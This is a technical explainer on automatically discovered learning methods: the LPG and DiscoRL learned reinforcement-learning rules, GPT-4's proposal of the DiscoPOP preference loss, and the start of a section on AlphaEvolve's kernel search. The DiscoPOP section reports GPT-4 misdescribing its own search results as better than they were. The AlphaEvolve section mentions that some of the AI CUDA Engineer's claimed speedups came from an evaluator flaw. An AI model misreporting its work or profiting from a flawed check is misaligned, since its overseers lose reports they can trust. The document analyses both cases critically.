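*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiscoRL's forerunner, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). Besides its policy, an LPG agent outputs 30 numbers as predictions for every situation, and nobody specifies what they should mean. The learned rule is a network with a memory that goes through the agent's last 20 steps in reverse order, so how it treats an early step can depend on what happened later. For each step, it receives the reward, the probability of the chosen action, the agent's predictions before and after the step, and two other values. It outputs a number that sets how strongly to raise or lower the probability of that action, and a target for each of the 30 predictions. The rule never receives the screen or the list of possible actions, so it can be used in any game.

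The search used 15 kinds of toy task, including some where the agent collected objects on a grid and others where its first action determined a reward that came only at the end of the episode. LPG, the rule the search found, beat A2C on most of these tasks. A2C is a standard hand-designed method, and the outer loop had used it to compute gradients during the search.

LPG agents also outscored humans on 14 of 57 Atari games, although LPG did worse than A2C overall. LPG beat humans on more games as Oh and colleagues added toy tasks to the search. The toy tasks don't entirely explain LPG's Atari results, because the researchers chose the final version of the rule and its settings based on how they performed on two of the Atari games.

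Letting the search choose the predictions improved performance on the training tasks. A control version, in which the agents learned ordinary value predictions and the search found only the policy part of the rule, did much worse than LPG. LPG's own predictions still resembled values. Some of the 30 numbers were high near rewarding squares, and these high numbers spread to neighbouring squares. A small network could work out the true values from LPG's predictions almost as accurately as from those of a standard method. It could also work out values that gave less weight to distant rewards, but a single standard prediction did not contain enough information for this.

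### How DiscoRL learns its rule

DiscoRL uses the same idea with richer predictions and far more computing power. The procedure goes like this:

1. Each agent plays its own game. It outputs a policy and two sets of predictions with no preset meaning: $y$ for the situation and $z$ for each possible action.
2. A second network, the meta-network, goes backwards through a stretch of the agent's experience, including its outputs, its rewards and the ends of episodes. It returns a target for the policy and for each set of predictions.
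3. The agent's weights change so that its outputs move closer to the targets.
4. After several such updates, the outer loop estimates how a small change to each weight of the meta-network would have affected the agents' later reward.
5. It combines these estimates across all agents and adjusts the meta-network.

If an agent's policy is 40% left and 60% right, and the target is 30% left and 70% right, step 3 makes the agent a little more likely to go right. A target can also depend on predictions the agent made several time steps later, so the rule can use bootstrapping but doesn't have to.

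During the search, new agents regularly replace old ones. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) gives agent lifetimes as 20 to 200 million steps. Afterwards the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

### The two objectives

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of an agent and $\eta$ for the weights of the meta-network. In simplified form, the inner loop is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{o \in \{\pi,\, y,\, z\}} D(\hat o, o_\theta) + L_{\text{aux}}\Bigr]$$

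The sum runs over the policy $\pi$ and the predictions $y$ and $z$. For each output $o$, $\hat o$ is the meta-network's target, and $D$ measures how far the agent's output is from it. The last term trains Q-values and one other prediction whose meanings people did define. The outer loop is

$$\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta_K)\right]$$

where $J$ is the return and $\theta_K$ are the agent's weights after $K$ updates with the rule $\eta$. The expectation averages over games and agents. To find out how to change $\eta$, the outer loop uses the meta-gradient:

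$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\eta \theta_K \, \nabla_\theta J(\theta_K)\right]$$

The first factor measures how the agent's weights would have differed under a slightly different rule, and the second measures how the return depends on those weights.

A game with two buttons and a single press illustrates the calculation. The right button gives a reward of 1 and the left button gives 0. A new agent presses right with probability 0.5. The rule has one adjustable number, $\eta$, which it adds to the probability of any press that was rewarded. Suppose $\eta$ starts at −0.1, so the rule discourages rewarded presses. Half of all presses are rewarded, so one update changes the probability of pressing right from 0.5 to an average of $0.5 + 0.5\eta = 0.45$. The expected reward after the update equals this average, so its slope with respect to $\eta$ is 0.5. Adding 0.4 times the slope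 raises $\eta$ to 0.1, and one update then takes the next new agent to an average of 0.55.

In practice, a search can differentiate through only a short part of an agent's lifetime. LPG's outer loop covered five updates at a time, or 6,400 steps of play, while lifetimes ran from one million to 30 million steps. The meta-gradient therefore misses any benefit that appears much later. This may be one reason evolution often learns better rules than meta-gradients do, a finding Goldie and colleagues report from a 2024 study by Jackson and others.

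LPG's outer loop also optimized for more than return. Oh and colleagues added bonuses for policies and predictions that stay uncertain, and penalties on large targets. Training tended to be very unstable if they left out the bonus for uncertain predictions or the penalties. The outer objective therefore partly reflected human preferences about how a rule should behave.

The inner objective is also odd because DiscoRL's targets move whenever the agent's own predictions change, whereas Lion with weight decay has a fixed problem to solve. No single quantity has to fall during DiscoRL's training. The LPG team pointed out that LPG's predictions could in principle cycle or diverge forever. In their grid-world tests, two sets of predictions with different random starting values converged to almost the same result, but this doesn't prove that predictions will always converge. The outer loop connects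 the targets to reward. It shaped them so that following them raised returns in the games used for the search, with no guarantee that this will happen in a new game.

### Disco57 and Disco103

The team produced two main versions of the rule, Disco57 and Disco103. They used 57 Atari games in the search for Disco57. For Disco103, they added ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. The table draws on *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper.

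| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the search | 128 | 206 |
| Computing power | 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | 13.86 | similar |
| ProcGen | better than published methods, without having trained on it | higher, but after training on it |
| Crafter, a survival game | competitive | human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest | higher score than Disco57 |
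| Sokoban, a puzzle game | lower than Disco103 | close to the best earlier result |

The Atari score averages the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. It beat the published scores of earlier hand-designed rules. The search for Disco57 used the same 57 games, so the score does not test whether the rule transfers. The results on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack do test this and are the stronger evidence. The rule also worked for agents with many more weights and much more training data than those in the search. Many of the optimizers in the Lion search failed when scaled up in this way.

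Oh and colleagues conclude that the method improves as the number and variety of environments increase. The comparison between the two versions is consistent with this, but Disco103 also used almost twice as much computing power, so the comparison can't show how much variety alone contributed.

The search found its best Atari rule after about 600 million steps per game, the equivalent of three ordinary training runs on each. That is few for a search that starts from random weights, but the total compute was still high. Disco103 took about 123,000 core-hours, compared with fewer than 400 for LPG on an older generation of the same chips.

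### What the extra predictions came to represent

Oh and colleagues found that the predictions contained information about events a moderate time ahead. Some rose sharply before large rewards, and others carried information about the future entropy of the policy, or how undecided the agent would soon be. The predictions also depended on different parts of the screen than the policy or the Q-values did. The search seems to have found something useful besides the usual estimate of future reward, whereas LPG's predictions had looked much like a set of ordinary values.

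The team also tested whether the rule used these predictions. Changing an agent's later predictions strongly changed the targets for its earlier ones, so the rule does bootstrap from them. This is better evidence than the correlations, because a prediction can rise before a reward without affecting what the agent learns. But the analysis doesn't explain what the rule does with any particular signal, such as why it should raise the probability of an action because the agent will soon be undecided. The analysis also covers only Disco57, as *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) points out, while the team released Disco103.

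### A rule that nobody can read

In 2021 Co-Reyes and colleagues argued for evolving formulas instead of training networks as rules, because a network's weights are opaque and specific to the domain in which it was trained. DiscoRL's results on new games have considerably weakened the objection about domain specificity, but the weights are still opaque. Goldie and colleagues call neural-network rules almost completely uninterpretable.

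One remedy is to search for a formula that gives the same outputs as the network. This has worked for a rule that used only two quantities. In 2022 Chris Lu and others trained a network to replace one part of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then studied the network and wrote down a formula that did much the same. But LPG has 19 inputs at every step and a memory of earlier steps. Goldie and colleagues estimate that a formula covering just 20 steps would need more than 380 variables, too many for current methods, so they didn't try.

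Disco103's opacity makes any flaws harder to find. Anyone who reads DQNReg's formula can work out that it acts like a small penalty on every step and may make an agent end an episode early, but a similar bias in Disco103 could be found only through experiments.

Luo tested one part of Disco103, a memory that lasts for an agent's whole life, by multiplying all the rewards by a constant in Catch, a game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. With its memory intact, the rule trained good agents for every multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, the rule worked only for multipliers from 1 to 1,000. So the memory allows the rule to learn from very small rewards, at least in this game. In a simplified version of Breakout, the reset made no such difference.

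Another of Luo's experiments shows that an agent's performance can be a misleading measure of the rule that trained it. When the controls in Catch suddenly reversed, agents trained with Disco103 recovered much better than agents trained with DQN. But the DQN agents were still learning from a large store of experience from before the change. When the stores were the same size, DQN did slightly better, so Disco103's apparent advantage had come from the difference in the amount of old data.

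### Tests and extensions in 2026

No group outside DeepMind appears to have repeated the search at full scale. Gaspard, an independent researcher, repeated it with about 1/150 of the steps that the best Atari rule needed. This search replaced the Atari games with sixteen artificial ones, in which random neural networks determined how the game responded to actions and which actions earned rewards. New agents learned better from the resulting rule than from its random starting version on all 26 games tested, including six that people had designed. This supports the central claim that meta-gradients can turn a random network into a working rule, though it was a single run and DQN still did better on most of the games.

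Gaspard's table for the six human-designed games also includes Disco103. Each score is an average over five agents after four million steps, and higher is better.

| Game | Random rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
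| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 did worse than DQN, a method from the 2010s, on four of the six games, and in Breakout it was barely better than a random rule. Gaspard's agents were small and received the contents of the game console's memory, whereas the agents in the *Nature* paper had large networks, saw the screen and trained for 200 million steps. The table is therefore weak evidence against the original results, but it suggests that Disco103 is unlikely to beat older methods when the network is small and the training run is short.

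Luo also had trouble training agents on the Atari game Pong, where all 30 attempts stayed close to the worst possible score. In a check after a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network no longer responded to the screen. Luo treats this as an undiagnosed fault in the set-up, not as evidence against the rule.

Disco103 was discovered in games where only one agent learns. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested it with partners that learn at the same time. In Overcooked, where two cooks share a cramped kitchen, the paper compared it with MAPPO, a hand-designed method for teams. Agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with, but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and collided with them less than half as often. The two methods also used different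 networks and stored experience differently, so the learning rule may not explain the whole gap. On a short navigation task, the team's rising score overstated how well Disco103 worked. When the trained agent played with its partner's untrained version, the pair did slightly worse than two untrained agents.

Other work changes the games used in the search. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design (2023)* adapted LPG's training grid worlds during the search, based on how much worse the learned rule performed than a reference algorithm. Gaspard's random games would remove the need for people to design games, but people still had to specify how to generate them and which ones to keep.

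### Informed steps without reasons

Like gradient steps on a learning rate, DiscoRL's proposer passes the causal test that random mutation fails. If researchers reversed the outer objective to favour rules whose agents earn less, the slope in the two-button game would become −0.5, and the next step would lower $\eta$.

Each step uses only local information, though. The meta-gradient compares the current rule with nearly identical rules over a short stretch of training. It contains no reason why a change helps and no plan for later changes. If a better rule is very different from the current one, the search can reach it only through a series of small changes that each seem to help. An engineer who wanted a rule to track the size of rewards might add a memory for that purpose. The gradient steps could not add a memory to Disco103, but they did produce a rule that used the one people had built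 in.

People also designed the form of the agents, the Q-values and the measure of distance to the targets, and they chose the games. Unlike with AutoML-Zero and Lion, they did not edit the result, a network that nobody knows how to edit by hand. Nor did they have to supply a working rule to start from, which a language model would have required, because the meta-gradient needed only random weights and a great deal of experience.

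## DiscoPOP, a preference loss proposed by GPT-4

In the search that Lu and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4 proposed loss functions and gave written reasons for them, whereas the gradient steps behind DiscoRL came with no reasons. The best-known result, DiscoPOP, trains language models to give answers that people prefer. In the researchers' tests it did as well as the standard loss or somewhat better, even though it pushes the model toward the answers people rejected at the start of training.

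### Preference training and the DPO loss

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the one someone preferred. It usually starts from a model, called the reference model, that has already learned to imitate good answers.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. The first trains a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score $r$. The scores should predict people's choices, with $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ as the probability that people choose the preferred answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The second trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, scaled by a constant $\beta$.

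In 2023 Rafailov and others found a way to do without the reward model, which they called direct preference optimization (DPO). For any given scores, the second stage has a known best solution:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same for the reference model. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so $r_w - r_l = \beta\rho$, with

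$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

The quantity $\rho$ measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer, relative to where it started. It is zero at the beginning. DPO applies the log loss to the predicted choice:

$$f_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\rho) = \log\left(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\right)$$

Suppose the preferred answer becomes 50% more likely and the rejected answer becomes half as likely. Then $\rho = \log 1.5 - \log 0.5 \approx 1.1$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Lu and colleagues used, the loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.666. The predicted chance that the preferred answer wins reaches 90% only at $\rho \approx 44$, so DPO keeps pushing $\rho$ up well beyond 1.1.

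*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that when $\rho$ is positive, the preferred answer may still be the less likely of the two, and both answers may have lost probability. For example, if the preferred answer's probability falls from 1% to 0.8% and the rejected one's from 4% to 2%, $\rho$ is about 0.47. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training library, DPO typically works by making rejected answers less likely rather than making preferred ones more likely.

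Other researchers soon proposed losses that apply different functions to $\beta\rho$. SLiC uses $\max(0,\, 1-\beta\rho)$, whose gradient is zero once $\beta\rho$ exceeds 1, and IPO uses a squared distance from a target. Lu and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to find a better function.

### The search

The prompt told GPT-4 that it was a machine-learning researcher who knew the literature on classification losses, and instructed it to be creative. The four human-designed losses in the prompt had scores between 7.60 and 7.89. Each reply had to begin with a "thought", GPT-4's reasoning about what to try next.

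Each loss that passed the automatic tests was used to train a version of Google's Gemma model with 7 billion weights on about 7,000 preference pairs. A run took about 30 minutes on eight A100 chips, so 100 losses needed roughly 400 chip-hours of training. Every run used the settings of an existing DPO recipe, including $\beta = 0.05$. These settings, if anything, favoured DPO over the new losses.

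The fitness score came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, each with a follow-up. The trained model answered them and GPT-4 graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 therefore both proposed the losses and judged the models trained with them. The prompt described the score only as performance on "a downstream task", so if the benchmark had changed, GPT-4 could have noticed only from the scores.

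### What guided GPT-4's proposals

Lu and colleagues first tried the method on an easier problem, a loss for classifying CIFAR-10 images. GPT-4 started with label smoothing and tuned it. It then raised the accuracy with a variant of squared error, and raised it again by combining the two ideas. The three best losses also beat cross-entropy on other networks and in training runs 20 times as long. GPT-4 chose what to combine based on how earlier losses had performed, whereas the search that found Baikal combined formulas by swapping random branches between them.

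Lu and colleagues tested which parts of the search mattered on the same image task. When they withheld the scores, GPT-4 found worse losses and improved on its own ideas less often. Its proposals therefore depended on the feedback, whereas a single random mutation does not. Removing the thoughts, hiding failed code, or changing the order in which GPT-4 saw earlier results made little difference.

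Sakana AI, the Japanese company that ran the project with researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, saw the thoughts as clear evidence of an intelligent process. The test without thoughts gives little support for this view, since the search did about as well without them. But the test compared only accuracy, so GPT-4 might have written different code without the thoughts that did equally well. It may also have needed little reasoning for a problem as familiar as image classification.

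Lu and colleagues also printed one complete run of the preference search, in which GPT-4 proposed 18 losses. Four failed the automatic tests, and only one of the other 14 scored higher than DPO. GPT-4 was sometimes wrong about its results. After its first loss scored 7.71, it wrote that this had outperformed SLiC's hinge loss and IPO, although the prompt gave their scores as 7.88 and 7.84. Two proposals later, it described a score of 7.74 as slightly better than DPO's 7.89.

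The best loss in this run, called PADLL, grew out of another mistake. GPT-4 proposed giving less weight to older training pairs, but its code gave less weight to pairs near the start of a batch, and a pair's place in the batch has nothing to do with its age. The resulting loss scored 7.872, only 0.003 more than GPT-4's previous best, or about half a grade point in total across 160 graded answers. GPT-4 nevertheless concluded that the weighting was promising and worth refining. It next proposed giving less weight to pairs that the model had got wrong, because they might be outliers or errors, and wrote code that halved the loss whenever $\rho$ was negative. This version was PADLL, which scored 7.941.

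GPT-4's proposals were informed, and PADLL's code implemented the reasoning GPT-4 gave for it. But GPT-4 also drew conclusions from differences that were probably noise, and a bad inference could still lead to a good idea. Selection was still needed to separate the good ideas from the bad, as in an evolutionary search.

### How people picked the winner

Lu and colleagues singled out DiscoPOP themselves after the search, although they say in the abstract that the discovery needed no expert human intervention. They listed the seven best losses, with scores from 7.900 to 7.978, and used each to train models for other tasks. DiscoPOP came sixth on that list, with 7.916 against 7.888 for DPO. They chose it because it did consistently well on the other tasks and had unusual properties.

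They were right not to rely on the fitness score. A second DPO model, Hugging Face's official one, which the recipe was meant to reproduce, scored 7.810, so two models trained with the same loss differed by 0.078, nearly three times DiscoPOP's lead over DPO. Taking the highest of many scores makes the problem worse. If the scores of equally good models varied with a standard deviation of 0.04, the highest of 100 scores would be about 0.10 above the average by chance.

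The top scorer, DBAQL, beat DPO by 0.09 on MT-Bench but did worse on seven of the eight win rates that Lu and colleagues later measured for chat and summarization. But DiscoPOP was chosen partly for its results on the other tasks, so those results are not an entirely independent test of it.

### A loss that starts in the wrong direction

At $\beta=0.05$, DiscoPOP is

$$f(\rho) = \bigl(1-\sigma(\rho)\bigr)\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\right) + \sigma(\rho)\,e^{-\beta\rho}$$

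The first part is DPO's loss and the second is an exponential loss. As $\rho$ increases, the weight $\sigma(\rho)$ shifts the loss from the first part to the second, so DiscoPOP is almost the same as DPO when $\rho$ is strongly negative, and only the exponential part matters when $\rho$ is strongly positive.

The blend causes trouble in the middle. At $\rho=0$ the DPO part is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, while the exponential part is 1. As $\rho$ rises through zero, the weight moves from the lower curve to the higher one. That raises the loss faster than the fall of the two curves lowers it:

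$$f'(0) = \frac{1-\ln 2}{4} - \frac{\beta}{4} - \frac{\beta}{2} \approx 0.077 - 0.0125 - 0.025 \approx +0.039$$

The first term comes from the moving weight, the second from the DPO part and the third from the exponential part. Because the slope is positive, gradient descent lowers $\rho$. Every pair starts at $\rho=0$, so a small first step makes the rejected answers relatively *more* likely.

| $\rho$ | DiscoPOP's loss | DiscoPOP's slope | DPO's slope |
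|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.974 | −0.031 | −0.031 |
| −2.37 (local minimum) | 0.786 | 0 | −0.026 |
| 0 (start) | 0.847 | +0.039 | −0.025 |
| 1.44 (local maximum) | 0.878 | 0 | −0.024 |
| 5 | 0.777 | −0.037 | −0.022 |
| 10 | 0.607 | −0.030 | −0.019 |

Unlike DPO, which always pushes the model toward the preferred answer, DiscoPOP pushes it away when the difference in log-ratios between the preferred and rejected answers is between −2.37 and 1.44. Training starts with this difference at 0, so a pair that follows only its own gradient ends up at the local minimum at −2.37.

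Lu and colleagues give the positions of the trough and the peak as values of $\beta\rho$, but the losses they report there, 0.786 and 0.878, are correct only if those positions are values of $\rho$. They also write that the loss has negative gradients at $\rho=0$, but the slope there is positive and the resulting change in $\rho$ is negative. Two printed versions of the formula have sign errors as well, but GPT-4's code is correct.

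The comments in that code describe the blend but don't mention the wrong-way push, which GPT-4 may not have detected. Human-designed preference losses normally slope downward at the start of training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which studies how preferred answers can lose probability during training, assumes this slope in its analysis. The assumption holds for DPO, IPO and SLiC unless the loss is already zero, but it fails for DiscoPOP, so the analysis in its current form does not apply there.

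### How most pairs get past the bump

Despite the bad start, most pairs end up on the correct side of the peak, above 1.44. In an experiment with film reviews, Lu and colleagues found 92.4% of the training pairs there, 6.2% below the trough and 1.35% in between.

The paper does not explain how so many pairs cross the peak, but a likely reason is that the bump is narrow compared with ordinary changes in $\rho$. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. If both answers have 100 tokens, and training makes each token of the preferred answer 2% more likely and each token of the rejected one 2% less likely, $\rho$ rises by about 4, which is more than the distance of 3.8 between the trough and the peak.

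The pairs also share the same weights, so an update that lowers $\rho$ for one pair can raise it for another. Once a pair has crossed the peak, DiscoPOP pushes its $\rho$ higher, with a gradient about 1.6 times as large as DPO's at $\rho = 10$. Pairs in the trough contribute little to the updates because the slope there is close to zero. The pairs to the right of the peak therefore have more and more influence on training, and what the model learns from them about good answers can move other pairs over the peak.

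Lu and colleagues suggest that the bump might even help, by adding randomness or by making the model learn some pairs before others. They also suggest that pairs with noisy or wrong labels end up in the trough. DPO keeps pushing the model to agree with a mislabelled pair, whereas DiscoPOP could leave it there.

To test this, they used a sentiment classifier to measure how different the two reviews in each pair were. The average difference was 0.98 for pairs between the trough and the peak and 3.90 for all the others, so the pairs in between were indeed harder to tell apart. But pairs below the trough were almost as close, at 1.14, while pairs beyond the peak averaged 4.09. (The paper prints these last two figures the other way round, but only this order gives its overall average of 3.86.)

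This is weak evidence that the trough does anything useful. Learning which of two similar reviews is better is hard with any loss, so many such pairs should end up near zero or on the wrong side. The test would need a model trained with DPO for comparison. The 1.35% is also a poor count of trapped pairs, because they could sit on either side of the lowest point.

### Trouble when $\beta$ changes

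In DPO, $\beta$ always multiplies $\rho$, so changing $\beta$ only stretches or squeezes the curve. Five of the seven losses on the list don't always multiply $\rho$ by $\beta$. In GPT-4's code for DiscoPOP, the weight is $\sigma(\rho)$, which doesn't include $\beta$, so the curve changes shape when $\beta$ changes. The problem didn't show up during the search because every run used the same $\beta$.

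Lu and colleagues corrected the weight to $\sigma(\beta\rho/0.05)$, which makes no difference at $\beta=0.05$ but can change the loss greatly at other values of $\beta$. At $\beta=2.5$ and $\rho=-10$, the original code gives a loss of about 3 million, while the corrected version gives 25, the same as DPO.

Even the corrected version failed at extreme values of $\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$, a model that was supposed to write positive film reviews wrote mostly negative ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that it was stuck in the trough. The formula supports this explanation, because at this $\beta$ the trough is at $\rho=-11.9$ and the peak at 7.2, so ordinary changes in $\rho$ are much less likely to move a pair out of the trough and past the peak.

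With $\beta$ at 2.5 or 5, the loss spiked and training collapsed. The loss's slope at the start of training is about $0.78\beta$, so at $\beta=5$ it is 3.9, a hundred times its value in the search. Lu and colleagues suggest limiting gradient size but did not report testing this.

### Results on other tasks

AlpacaEval 2.0 reports how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to those of another model. The length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. For the task of summarizing Reddit posts, Lu and colleagues retrained the models and had a GPT-4 judge compare their summaries with ones that people had preferred. The table shows DPO, the official DPO model and four of the seven discovered losses. The ± figures are standard errors.

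| Loss | MT-Bench (fitness score) | Length-controlled wins against GPT-4 | Length-controlled wins against the starting model | Summary wins against human-preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 12.8 ± 0.7% | 63.3 ± 0.3% | 88.3 ± 1.1% |
| DPO, official model | 7.810 | 14.7 ± 0.7% | 59.9 ± 0.4% | not tested |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 11.4 ± 0.6% | 54.4 ± 0.4% | 84.7 ± 1.2% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.9 ± 0.7% | 64.1 ± 0.3% | 88.5 ± 1.1% |
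| AQFL | 7.931 | 15.6 ± 0.7% | 64.4 ± 0.3% | 85.0 ± 1.2% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 14.8 ± 0.7% | 65.2 ± 0.3% | 87.6 ± 1.1% |

Lu and colleagues emphasize the win rate against GPT-4 without length control, where DiscoPOP scored 13.2% and DPO 11.2%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With length control, DiscoPOP is level with the official DPO model.

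DiscoPOP's clearest lead over DPO is in comparisons with the starting model, where it is 1.8 points ahead with standard errors of only 0.3. But the standard errors reflect the limited number of test questions and don't account for differences between training runs. The two DPO models are 3.5 points apart on this measure. Without several training runs for each loss, nobody can tell how much of DiscoPOP's lead comes from the loss. On summaries, DPO and DiscoPOP are practically tied.

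In the film-review experiment, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive reviews. A sentiment classifier, not GPT-4, scored the reviews, and the researchers also measured how far each model drifted from the reference model. At $\beta$ values of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP scored higher than DPO with less drift. Its advantage over all the other losses was slight.

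### Preferences or a judge's score

DiscoPOP's inner loop lowers a loss computed from recorded preferences, while the outer loop selected for grades from GPT-4, and improving one doesn't always improve the other. Lu and colleagues plotted preference accuracy, the share of pairs for which $\rho$ is positive, for DPO, SLiC, PADLL and DiscoPOP. DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy, although it scored higher on MT-Bench than DPO and SLiC. Its low accuracy is consistent with the formula, since a pair left in the trough counts as an error. Because GPT-4 gave the resulting model slightly better grades, the search accepted a loss that was worse at fitting the recorded preferences.

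This may be a reasonable tradeoff. Recorded preferences contain mistakes, and people care more about a model's answers than about $\rho$. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that preference learning should be judged by a form of win rate, meaning how often people would prefer the model's answers to another model's. They say DPO does not optimize this directly. An outer loop that grades the model's answers could therefore correct for something DPO's loss misses.

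That depends on how closely the judge's preferences match people's. Lu and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes. Such a correlation supports using the judge to compare models that differ widely in ability, but it is little evidence that the judge can rank models that differ only in their loss.

The judge's bias toward length was also large. Correcting for it cut DiscoPOP's win rate over the starting model from 79% to 65%, and DPO's fell by about as much. MT-Bench, which supplied the fitness score, has no such correction, so the search could reward a loss for making answers longer. The later chat and summary tests also used GPT-4 judges, so they would share any other biases of the original judge. Only the film-review test avoided these biases, by using a classifier, but the classifier measured how positive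 a review was, not whether people liked the review.

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searched for a preference loss on simulated robot tasks, then transferred it to language models. It notes that DiscoPOP's search instead optimized directly on the final task. Searching on a separate task prevents the loss from adapting to the quirks of a chat judge, but the resulting loss may suit robots better than language.

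### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Two large comparisons of preference methods left out DiscoPOP, so they provide only indirect evidence about it. One of them, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), tested 17 methods in more than 3,500 training runs and tuned each method. DPO and IPO were among the best.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on school maths problems, training a model with 1.5 billion weights five times with each loss. No variant was significantly better than DPO. The best one scored 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, a gap that might be real but was not significant after Li corrected for the number of comparisons. One variant, SimPO, was clearly worse, at 38.2%.

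Li also found that rankings changed with model size. SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion weights and the best at 7 billion, scoring 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. The DiscoPOP search used a single model, so its ranking of losses might not hold for larger models. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2025) also found that DPO, SimPO and a length-normalized DPO performed about equally at their best settings, but other settings affected them very differently. A search with a fixed $\beta$ can therefore rank a loss above others only because it suits that $\beta$.

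These results make a large general advantage for DiscoPOP unlikely, though they don't rule out a small one in chat. Hugging Face offers DiscoPOP as an option in its training library but keeps DPO as the default. The library's manual overstates the results when it says that DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on all three of the original tasks, since DPO was slightly ahead on most of the summarization measures.

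Later searches have kept the loop of proposing, training and selecting. *AutoPref* (2026) uses a language model to find preference losses for combinatorial problems, such as planning short delivery routes. It also screens how candidates behave before full training runs. The automatic tests in the DiscoPOP search checked little more than whether the code worked. A test that required the slope at $\rho=0$ to be negative would have rejected DiscoPOP before any training.

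## AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer, faster code for training

Unlike a new loss function such as DiscoPOP, a new kernel should change only how quickly a model learns, not what it learns. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaEvolve had sped up a kernel used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models, and thereby cut training time by 1%. Three months earlier, Sakana AI had announced far larger speedups from its AI CUDA Engineer, but some of them came from a flaw in the evaluator.

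### How AlphaEvolve proposes a change

In each cycle, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program and a few others from its archive, has a language model edit the parent, and stores the result with its score. According to Novikov and colleagues, the user marks the blocks of code that the system may edit and can add background to the prompt, such as research papers. The model quotes the lines to replace and writes new ones.

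Two Gemini models propose the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and supplies many ideas, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies a better one. The archive keeps different kinds of good programs so one early success does not crowd out the others. The evaluator can begin with easy tests and save the harder ones for programs that pass. AlphaEvolve runs these tests during evolution, whereas the Lion search ran its tests of increasing size only after evolution had finished.

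The proposals draw on published research. In one example, a model prompted to improve an image classifier replaced Adam with AdamW, and its output gave the reason that AdamW is generally the better choice. Researchers had already discovered and published weight decay, so the model did not have to find it. This prior knowledge helps explain why AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, while AutoML-Zero evaluated a trillion programs.

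### Tiling Gemini's matrix multiplications

A chip has a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units and a much larger, slower one further away. Large matrices don't fit in the fast memory, so a kernel cuts them into blocks, called tiles, and multiplies those.

Suppose the kernel multiplies two matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, using square tiles with $b$ rows and columns. For each tile of the result, it reads $n/b$ tiles from each matrix, or $2nb$ numbers. The result has $(n/b)^2$ tiles, so the kernel reads

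$$\left(\frac{n}{b}\right)^2 \times 2nb = \frac{2n^3}{b}$$

numbers from the slow memory. For $n = 1{,}024$, that is about 67 million numbers with $b=32$ and 17 million with $b=128$.

Larger tiles reduce the amount of data read, but they have to fit into the fast memory and can waste work at the edges. If the kernel pads incomplete tiles with zeros, a matrix with 300 rows takes two 256-row tiles, or 512 rows of work, but three 128-row tiles, or only 384 rows of work. The best tile size therefore depends on the shape of the matrices, and on details of the chip and the compiler.

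Engineers can search for the best tile size whenever the shapes change, but this interrupts research. They can instead write a heuristic, a short piece of code that chooses the tile size based on the shapes. Google's experts had written one for this kernel, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one.

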